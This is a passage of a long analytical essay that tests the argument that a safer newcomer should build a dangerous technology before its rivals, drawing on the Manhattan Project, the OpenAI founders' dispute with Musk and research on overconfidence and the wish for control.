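Alsos was an Allied mission that followed the advancing armies and searched for German nuclear research. In November 1944 it reached the university at Strasbourg, where the Nazis had installed several leading scientists. HistoryNet describes how Goudsmit and a colleague read the captured papers by candlelight while German guns shelled the city. They learned that the Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235 and had never achieved a chain reaction, which put them about where the Americans had been in 1940.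 In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, Walker (1990) argues that this small effort was a weapons programme, despite what its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, said after the war, and that the Germans understood the physics better than Goudsmit thought.

In January 1944, Groves replied to the British that he agreed the Germans were unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but could not accept this as final while any definite possibility remained that it was wrong. This was a sensible rule for an army that wanted to avoid a terrible surprise, but a poor one for deciding when to stop, because nobody can prove that a secret programme does not exist until they have occupied the country. Under this rule, the work would go on until Germany surrendered, however weak the evidence of a German bomb became.

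By then the project had another target. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science for Roosevelt, told him in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. Japan had no bomb to deter, so a project that began as protection against a nuclear attack was becoming a way to carry one out. Wellerstein stresses that this happened gradually. Nobody had to announce on a particular day that the original reason had gone and ask whether the new one was good enough.

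### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb, early in 1944. He realized almost at once that his fear was probably groundless. The project was taking the Americans so long, even with enormous resources and no bombs falling on them, that the Germans were unlikely to finish before they lost the war. He stayed in case they had found a shortcut. In March, according to his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally. When he learned late in the year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The security chief insisted that he tell nobody at Los Alamos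 why he was leaving.

In the essay, Rotblat also gave other scientists' reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity. These scientists had done the calculations and wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and they thought they should join the debate about its use only after the test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to work on preventing its further use once there was peace. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped when the German danger passed, but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat described all three groups as scientists with a social conscience, and wrote that most of the others were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

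None of these reasons concerned Germany, so the evidence from Strasbourg could not affect them. Scientists who planned to exert influence later also misjudged how much time they would have. The test took place on 16 July 1945, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. Scientists who waited for the test before speaking up had three weeks to influence the bomb's first use, and those who waited for peace had no chance to do so.

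The story that Rotblat alone left the project for reasons of conscience may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that Rotblat's superiors partly pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project, and it suited the head of the British team to get rid of members who were not British. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship because he meant to go home and rebuild Polish science. His wife was still in Poland, and he learned only in 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her. Back in England, he went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British bomb programme. He first told the story publicly forty years later, and said he was leaving out personal matters that were not unimportant.

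If Brown is right, conscience is an even less reliable check on this kind of work. Thousands of people worked at Los Alamos, and many of the leading scientists had joined out of fear of Germany, but perhaps none of them left purely because that fear had gone. Rotblat himself wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

### Advice from the people who built it

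Szilard stayed too, as chief physicist at the Chicago laboratory, and tried to use his position to influence what happened to the bomb. In March 1945 he drafted another letter for Einstein to send to Roosevelt, who died before seeing it. In May he and the chemist Harold Urey went to see James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Byrnes thought the bomb would help satisfy Congress and intimidate Stalin.

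The formal advice came from the Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired and which included Byrnes, other senior officials and three scientific administrators. On 1 June it concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). A group of seven scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, wrote their objections only after Compton had brought this news there. Franck had joined the project in 1942 on the condition that he could put his views on using the bomb to someone at the top if America got it first. This was about as close as anybody came to setting a condition for leaving the project, though it promised him only a hearing.

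In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) said that fear of Germany had been the main reason American scientists pressed for the bomb. They now feared an arms race, and argued that the American lead could not last because foreign scientists knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it very hard to persuade anyone that America sincerely wanted to abolish such weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island, then using it on Japan only if the United Nations and the American public approved.

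The report also addresses readers who thought international control hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, it says, America should put off revealing the bomb, so that its rivals would start later and without knowing for certain that such a weapon worked. This is a rare case of people taking a lead seriously enough to ask how to lengthen it. The report's guess was that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

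Officials filed the Franck Report, and when the scientists who wrote it asked to publish it in 1946, censors cut several passages that had no technical content. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) recovered a sentence that someone had both typed over and inked out. In it, the scientists feared that an early, unannounced attack might lead other nations to see America as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein was not quite sure he had read the word "nascent" correctly.

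Stimson's committee also had a scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer (who directed Los Alamos), Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence. They had far better access than Franck, and they disagreed with him. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, wrote on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Despite making this recommendation, they added that scientists had no special claim to decide such questions and no special competence in politics or war.

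In the same note the panel advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking how they could all cooperate. At Potsdam in July, Truman only mentioned to Stalin that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Officials followed the panel's advice where it matched what the committee had already decided and largely ignored the rest, so the panel's access to power is weak evidence that its members had influence.

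Szilard's last attempt was a petition. In the first version, of 3 July, he asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago, and he softened it to win more. In the version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers accepted that the bomb might be used if Japan refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. They said that the danger of a German attack had passed, and that America's lead carried "the obligation of restraint".

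The petition had to go through official channels. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that it passed from Szilard to Compton, then to an army colonel, and then to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant of Stimson's then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller had planned to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened. Officials afterwards sorted the signers into lists of "Important" and "Not Important", and few of the signers could continue working on weapons.

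The scientists' objections never reached Truman, so it is hard to say that he overruled them. Groves wrote in his memoirs that Truman essentially decided not to interfere with existing plans. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. If Truman had consulted the four he was most likely to trust, they would have told him to go ahead.

### Starting, continuing and steering

Einstein came to regret his letter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him as saying that had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger." But he couldn't have known, and a reasonable precaution isn't a mistake just because the danger never arrives. The decision to start the project is the strongest support this history offers for the argument for control, because Germany was a real rival with a head start in the science, and waiting for proof of a German bomb might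 have meant waiting until one exploded.

The bomb project was justified as insurance against Germany, but it continued after that danger had passed. The case for continuing in 1945 had to rest on Japan, the Soviet Union or curiosity, and anyone persuaded by those reasons would not have needed the argument about Germany. Few of the scientists who had joined because of Germany seem to have treated its defeat as a reason to stop. They had not agreed beforehand on what evidence would show that the danger was over, and the general who collected the evidence had set a standard that it could hardly meet before the war in Europe ended.

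On steering, the answer depends on whose control is meant. The United States got the bomb before Germany and kept command of it, so the argument held for a state. The physicists who made the argument did not gain control themselves. They had the idea, pressed governments to act on it and did much of the work, but by 1945 a general could stop their letters. The founder of a company begins with much more formal authority than a physicist on an army project, so the comparison is limited. Still, in the terms of the worked example, *m*, the risk if the newcomer builds the technology, was the risk of a bomb controlled by whoever was running the American government when it was ready, not by Szilard or Rotblat. That person was Harry Truman, which nobody would have guessed in 1939.

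## Trusting oneself more than one's rivals

The physicists who feared a German bomb had little reason to doubt that one would be safer with them than with Hitler. The comparison is harder for the founders of AI companies, because many of them have worked in the same laboratories and give similar warnings. Yet each has to believe that the others would handle the danger worse.

In the worked example, this belief corresponds to the gap between *r*, the rival's risk, and *m*, the newcomer's. If the newcomer has underestimated its own risk, and *m* is 18% instead of 10%, its control removes only 0.6 percentage points of risk instead of 3, and even a small race effect makes joining harmful.

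OpenAI is the best-documented case because Elon Musk's lawsuit against his co-founders made years of private emails public. OpenAI (2024) also published a selection in a post arguing that Musk had wanted the company for himself.

### Someone other than Google

Musk's fear of Google grew out of his friendship with Larry Page, one of its founders. He used to stay at Page's house and talk to him about AI late into the night. As Musk tells it, Page wanted to build a kind of digital god and took safety too lightly. At one of Musk's birthday parties, Page described a future in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed, with the best one winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, and Musk later said this was the last straw. The New York Times put the party in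 2015, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson put it in 2013. Musk has told the story many times and Page hardly at all, so it is hard to know how fair it is to Page.

In his email to Musk of 25 May 2015, Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. A month later he suggested five people to govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. These five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

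Altman gave no reason in these emails for thinking that the five would decide better than Google's leaders. Saying that someone other than Google should get there first is a claim about *r*, but the argument also needs a claim about *m*. Even the claim about *r* was weaker than it looked, because the founders of DeepMind, the laboratory OpenAI had to beat, worried about AI too. One of them, Shane Legg, called it his number one risk for the century in 2011, and they reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling the London company to Google in 2014. Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind.

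None of this reassured him. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He seems to have feared Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, at least as much as Page. That month he also told colleagues it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is reasonable advice for winning a market, but someone who follows it when deciding whether a rival is dangerous enough to justify a second laboratory has already assumed that the answer is yes.

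OpenAI's founders were confident that they were in the right. On the day it launched, in December 2015, Altman reported that his recruits were saying DeepMind could make all the counter-offers it liked, because it didn't have right on its side. Musk told the new team that much larger organisations outgunned them, "but we have right on our side".

The founders had some grounds for trusting themselves more than their rivals. OpenAI was a nonprofit that promised to spread AI widely so that no one company or person would control it. But in January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied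 "Yup" five minutes later. Within a month of the launch, the founders had privately agreed that they would later give up one of the main things that set them apart from Google. Becoming less open may well have been the safer policy, since publishing a dangerous design could be reckless, but it meant that more of the case for OpenAI rested on the character of the people running it.

### Who would be in charge

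By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. They and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company but fell out over who would control it.

In late August Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, sent Musk notes on what Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he spent enough time on the company. They insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI once it existed. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company. By early September he was asking for 50% to 60% of the shares.

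Just after midnight on 13 September, Musk sent a proposal for the board. He would appoint four directors, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold the other three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people, and at 16 his share of the seats would fall from 57% to 25%. He added that if everyone else they had asked to join opposed the four of them, they should probably lose.

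However, the board could add a new member only if all but one of the directors agreed. Any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked a new member, so he would have lost his majority only if he was willing to. He may have fully intended to give it up, but the others had to decide whether to rely on that intention when they thought the technology might determine the future of the world.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been about to agree to a deal with Musk when they realised they had made a mistake. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that he had shown during the negotiation that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying he hated being one. They feared that he would keep control as the company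 approached AGI, whatever he intended now. They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Because they shared his fear that Hassabis would create one, they thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once a company is on track to build AGI, it matters far more than any individual. That is a strong argument against relying on individual conscience to restrain such a company, and Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos supports it, since the bomb project continued without him.

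In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman also questioned Altman. They credited him with standing his ground against Musk when they had not, but said they couldn't fully trust his judgements because they didn't understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise. They didn't see why he too wanted the title of chief executive so much, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money keep them quiet.

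Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until Sutskever and Brockman committed to staying, because otherwise he would be paying for them to create a start-up. Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, had found their messages childish at times, and wanted ten days away to decide how much he could trust them. Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman had founded OpenAI on the understanding that they would be safer than Google, but within two years they did not trust one another with it.

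### What the trial added

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, when he was running a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves, and asked the court to remove both from their posts. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), each side said that it had wanted to prevent any one person from controlling AGI and that the other had been trying to take control of it.

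Musk testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which at the time had all the money, computers and talent. He said he could have founded OpenAI as an ordinary company but deliberately chose a nonprofit for the public good. According to Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026), he repeated that his majority would have shrunk as the company took on shareholders, much as his stake in Tesla had fallen to about 15%. OpenAI's side replied that he had given no assurance of this. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) claims that in 2017 he also justified wanting full control by saying he had been burned before without it.

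According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman told the jury that Musk had refused to sign a contract making his control temporary. Altman recalled that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Inheritance is an unreliable way to keep AGI with someone careful. But Altman was a defendant describing a conversation from almost nine years earlier, and he also recalled Musk saying that he hadn't thought about it much.

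Musk's lawyer then asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said, "I believe so." Ruwitch's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that he also conceded that he had surely not told the truth at times in his life, and that he had heard business associates call him a liar. Former colleagues, including directors who had briefly removed him in 2023, testified to doubts about his honesty.

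Brockman's private notes from November 2017 also reflect badly on OpenAI's side. He wrote of Musk that "we want him out", and that turning the nonprofit into a company without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". If they did so, he thought, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI answers that the founders never accepted Musk's terms for committing to the nonprofit, so nobody lied to him. Brockman at least saw how his own conduct might look to Musk, which few people in this history seem to have done with their rivals.

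The verdict settled none of this because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that unanimous decision on 18 May in less than two hours. They were only advising the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The jury also did not rule on OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", which, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, rested on Musk's attempts to hire away staff for a rival business. Musk said he would appeal.

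The judge had made the more telling remark weeks earlier, with the jury out of the room, when she observed that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. He would presumably answer with the argument for control, since OpenAI is now the rival he distrusts, as Google was in 2015.

### At most one of them is right

If Musk thinks he would be safer than Altman, and Altman thinks he would be safer than Musk, at least one of them is wrong. If several leaders each think they are the safest in the field, one of them may be right, but no more than one. A leader's sincere belief that they are the safest is therefore poor evidence that they are, because the leaders who are wrong believe it just as sincerely.

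The argument for control holds if the newcomer is safer than the developer it displaces, and several companies could meet that standard at once. But they can't all be safer than each other, and the OpenAI quarrel was about who was safer. Musk's plan was justified only if he would be safer than Hassabis, and his co-founders were right to refuse it only if they would be safer without him.

Psychologists have found that people are especially prone to overrate their own morality. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on thirty traits related to morality, sociability or competence. People rated themselves well above average on the moral traits, such as honesty.

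Rating oneself as more moral than other people can be reasonable. Some people really are more honest than average, and a person knows a lot about his own conduct and little about a stranger's, so he may have good reason to rate the stranger more cautiously. Tappin and McKay tried to separate the reasonable part of the gap between these ratings from the rest. They found that virtually everyone inflated their own moral qualities more than was reasonable, and more than they inflated their other qualities. The inflation was unrelated to self-esteem, so a modest manner doesn't show that someone is free of it.

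In an earlier British study, Constantine Sedikides and colleagues asked convicted prisoners similar questions. The prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the public on every trait except being law-abiding, on which they rated themselves equal.

Neither study examined executives, and a score for honesty is not an estimate of *m*. Building a dangerous technology safely takes skill and resources as well as good character, so a kind person with a bad design could do more harm than an unpleasant person with a good one. But founders overrate their skill too. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Almost nine years later, nobody has solved it. Musk was no better at judging others. In December 2018 he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of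 staying relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI did get much more money, but Musk had made little allowance for that when he put the chance at zero.

Leaders may trust themselves more than their rivals partly because people judge themselves by their intentions and others by their actions. Musk knew that he meant to give up control, but Sutskever and Brockman could see only that he kept asking for it. Each side could honestly conclude from what it knew that it was the safer one.

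### The most confident person acts first

The person who starts an AI company is whoever is most convinced that it is a good idea, so inflated confidence matters more than it would if a typical person decided. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people who all want what is best for everyone could each take some step on their own. Each estimates, with some error, whether it would do more good than harm. The step happens whenever the most optimistic of them approves, even if all the others think it is a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg compared this to an auction for an oil field, in which the winner tends to be the bidder who has overestimated its value the most.

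Take a step that would in fact be harmful, and five people who judge it independently, each with a 20% chance of wrongly approving. The chance that all five correctly refuse is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. So there is a 67% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. Each person is right four times out of five, yet the group does the harmful thing two times out of three. If the step needed a majority instead, more judges would make the group safer:

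| Independent judges | Harmful step happens if any one can act | Harmful step happens if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 9 | 87% | 2% |

The curse also changes what a person should conclude from their own judgement. Suppose five judges independently assess a step that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each would approve a beneficial step 80% of the time and a harmful one 20% of the time. A judge who approves and knows nothing about the others should be 80% confident that the step is beneficial. If the judge then learns that the other four refused, the chance falls to about 1.5%. Bostrom and his colleagues suggested that the judges talk first, let a vote decide, or at least each ask what it would mean to be the only person willing to act.

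Physicists faced this kind of problem in 1939, because one team, Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, defeated the plan for secrecy on its own.

AI fits the model less neatly. The founders of AI companies do not judge independently, since they read the same authors (Altman and Musk had both recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*) and talk to one another. If all five judges in the example shared exactly the same error, the risk would be 20%, the same as with one judge. The curse also applies only to harmful steps. If another laboratory would make the world safer, it is good that a single founder can start one. And by 2015 DeepMind was already trying to build AGI, so OpenAI's founders could no longer prevent the first attempt and were deciding whether to add a competitor.

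For self-trust, though, the curse may be worse than it appears from the table. People who think they would be about as safe as Google have no safety reason to found a rival, so they stay out. Those who found one for safety reasons are disproportionately the people who put their own *m* lowest, and some of them put it too low. A field can therefore fill with overconfident founders even if most people who considered joining were quite realistic about themselves.

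### Checking the comparison from outside

Some AI developers are right to think they are more careful than a rival. Outsiders can sometimes tell which by comparing how much each developer spends on safety, how it tests models before release and what it publishes about failures. An insurer does the same with accident records when two drivers each claim to be the safer one.

In July 2025, a panel of experts graded seven companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk that Musk helped to fund in 2015. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Musk's xAI and Meta each got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. These grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a company can score better by documenting its work well. Still, they are some evidence for a company near the top that claims to be safer than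 one near the bottom. They are much weaker evidence for one that claims to be safer than its nearest rival, which is often the developer it would displace. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI as capable as people or more so, so *r* and *m* may both be far too high even if the gap between them is real.

Shared tests would be better evidence than disclosures. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been planning a standards body for the most capable models, due around the end of 2026. But they disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave testing to third parties, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026).

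A leader's willingness to accept binding limits is also evidence of whether they can be trusted, and anyone negotiating with them can observe it. Sutskever and Brockman looked at what Musk was asking for and how hard he resisted limits on it, without trying to settle whether he was a good man. They offered to make themselves easy to fire if he would work with them on other terms. A person who expects to stay trustworthy gives up little besides some flexibility by signing a promise to hand over power. Founders have ordinary business reasons for wanting control, so refusing to sign doesn't prove bad intentions. But it leaves everyone else relying on the founder's word, when rivals also say they can be trusted.

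### The ring of power

Early on 10 April 2026, weeks before the trial, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Nobody was hurt. Altman published a blog post that day trying to explain why there had been so much drama between AI companies. He said that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". The ring in *The Lord of the Rings* gives its wearer the power to dominate others and corrupts almost everyone who holds it. PC Gamer's *'It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it'* quotes his clarification that by the ring he meant "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself.

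The comparison suits the argument for control better than most, because in Tolkien's story the wizard Gandalf refuses the ring knowing that he would want to use it to do good, and he expects that wish to corrupt him. Altman did not exempt himself entirely. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him calling himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". But he also said he was proud of having refused Musk unilateral control, so in his account Musk was the person most clearly tempted by the ring.

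Altman's alternative was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he saw two ways to do this, by empowering individuals and by keeping the democratic system in control. He said OpenAI wanted a voice, but not all the power.

He had used almost the same words in June 2015, when he told Musk in an email that AI should serve "individual empowerment" and proposed that five people govern it. The two ideas conflict less than they seem to, because hundreds of millions of people can use OpenAI's models without influencing what the company trains next or how quickly. Only the democratic half of Altman's proposal would limit OpenAI, and it depends on laws that governments would have to write.

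Altman returned to the subject in October 2026, when he took his staff through three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu summarises them as an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman opposed the third and leaned towards the first. He also told his staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for the others to agree.

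## Other motives: the wish to decide, and money

A leader may refuse to give up an advantage until rivals do the same purely out of concern for safety, or because they like being in charge or stand to make a fortune. Musk's demand for control of OpenAI in 2017 fits any of these explanations. Asking leaders about their motives reveals little, because they have good reason to name safety and may sincerely believe it is their motive. Experiments can at least show how much people want control when safety is not at stake.

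### Paying to stay in charge

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, had students in Zurich play a card game in pairs. One player, the principal, started each round with the right to pick a card for both of them. The other player was the agent. A round went like this:

1. The computer showed 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Among the face-down cards, a red one paid the principal 40 points, a blue one paid the agent 40, and the other 33 paid nothing.
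2. The principal either kept the right to pick or gave it to the agent.
3. Each player privately bought a chance of seeing what all the cards were. A better chance cost more.
4. The player without the right to pick recommended a card, and the other player picked one.

In two versions of the game, the blue card paid the principal 35 points, almost as much as the red one. Principals who cared only about money would always have handed over the right to pick in these versions, because an agent who can choose the blue card will search harder for it, and the principal can spend less on searching. Principals handed over the right in 35.5% of rounds in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who did earned 30.4% and 44.5% more than those who did not.

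Pessimism about the agents does not explain why principals kept control. The principals also guessed how hard the agent would search, and by their own guesses most of them would have gained from handing control over. Inexperience also explains little. In a 50-round game with larger gains from handing over control, principals still did so only 56.5% of the time in the last 25 rounds.

Fehr and his colleagues think the principals disliked being overruled. Some principals gave the agent control, found the red card, and then saw the agent pick the blue one. They were less likely to give up control again than principals who had found nothing, although the blue card paid both groups the same. Anticipated regret could also explain this pattern, since a principal who finds the red card knows what keeping control would have earned.

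The gap in earnings is not a clean measure of how much the players valued control, because those who handed over may have differed from the rest in other ways. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured this value more directly in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). They asked each principal how much effort an agent would have to put in before she would hand over a decision. At that point, keeping the decision and giving it away should be worth the same to her. Later they presented the possible payoffs from each option as a plain lottery, with no decision attached, and found the sure sum she would accept in place of each. On average, people valued the lottery from handing over 16.7% more highly than the one from keeping control, which means they had been turning down the better gamble in order to decide for themselves.

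In both experiments, keeping control also meant having power over somebody else. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) tested the wish for control without that power. Participants saw some quiz questions that they would answer themselves and others that a stranger would answer, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. They then repeatedly chose whether a payment would depend on their own answer or the stranger's. To make the most money by their own estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from these bets.

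This premium is in addition to the effect of overconfidence, because people's estimates already reflect how much they overrate themselves. In an earlier version of the paper with somewhat different figures, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) attributed about a third of the excess betting on oneself to the wish for control and the rest to overconfidence. The most common premium in that version was zero, but more than a quarter of participants would pay for control, and a few would pay to avoid it. A separate group that chose without estimating any probabilities bet on themselves even more often.

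*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, 2024) tested three possible motives for wanting control in France and Japan: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. This motive is harder to notice in oneself than a desire for power, which a founder might recognise as ambition. A founder who hates to let anything important depend on other people can easily mistake that feeling for concern about safety.

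A premium of this size could make catastrophe more likely. Suppose a founder would accept a 10% lower chance of success to be in charge, which is within the range Owens and his colleagues measured. If a rival has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the founder would still prefer to be in charge with a 72% chance. The risk of catastrophe would then rise from 20% to 28%, even if the founder were certain to displace the rival.

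Nobody has measured this preference where the stakes are catastrophic, and people may think harder about extinction than about a quiz. Bartling and his colleagues found that the premium survived when they raised the stakes, but these were still sums a student might win in an afternoon. Heads of companies also delegate constantly, and those who can't bear to probably don't keep the job. But founders choose their role, and people with a strong taste for autonomy seem more likely to start a company than to join someone else's. Freundt and Herz found that this taste varied widely in a large online sample. My guess is that the premium is higher among founders than the student average, but no experiment has shown it.

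### Lottery tickets and passenger seats

Control might also make a risk look smaller than it is. Ellen Langer, the psychologist who named this idea, defined it in *The Illusion of Control* (1975) as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. In her best-known study, some people chose a lottery ticket and others received one. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, the choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. In another study, described by Clark and Wohl (2021), some participants learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

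The finding about choice has not held up well. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to confirm it, but in 17 experiments with 10,825 people they found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. In one experiment, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a number from one to six. Those who picked their own number and those who were given a random one both bet 21 cents on average. Klusowski and her colleagues suggest that Langer's choosers may have just liked their tickets more, or feared the regret of selling a winner.

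Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last of those experiments with 3,064 people. They hid a prize at random in one of three boxes, told participants that each box was equally likely to hold it, and asked them for the odds. About 22% gave unequal odds, whether or not they had chosen a box themselves.

A related experiment has held up better when repeated. In 1975 Langer and Jane Roth had people predict coin tosses and arranged for some of them to be right mostly at the start. Those people thought they were better at predicting coin tosses. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful online repeat from 2022, though with a smaller effect than expected. Early success may contribute more than choice to a false sense of control.

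Driving resembles running a company more than a lottery does, because a driver has some control. For *It Won't Happen to Me* (1993), Frank McKenna asked drivers how likely they were, compared with other people, to have various accidents. They thought they were safer than average at the wheel but not in the passenger seat. If they had simply been optimistic, they would have expected good luck in both seats. The difference was largest for accidents that a driver can help prevent. Doğan later compared the two roles among 307 drivers and again found that they rated the risk differently in each, and that a stronger illusion of control was associated with more accidents.

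Founders have control over their own laboratory but not over a rival's. If they judge risk as McKenna's drivers did, *r* will look larger than *m* to each of them even when the two laboratories are equally safe. A founder under this illusion could still believe that AI is dangerous, but would think it safer in their own hands.

Experience may not correct this. *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception* found that drivers became more optimistic the longer they had been driving. Most careless journeys end safely, so a bad driver can seem skilled for years. Similarly, a company that has released ten models without a catastrophe has learned much less about the risks of a far more capable eleventh model than about those of the first ten.

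The comparison is limited because drivers answer a questionnaire from intuition, whereas an AI company employs people to look for dangers and can invite outsiders to check their work. These people can correct a leader's estimate if the leader listens, but they can measure some parts of the risk much better than others. The company controls its own tests and when it releases a model, but not whether a rival releases first, whether thieves copy the model, or whether a safety method that works now will work on later systems. A leader who thinks mainly about the parts under the company's control will underestimate *m*.

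### The charge that the warnings are good for business

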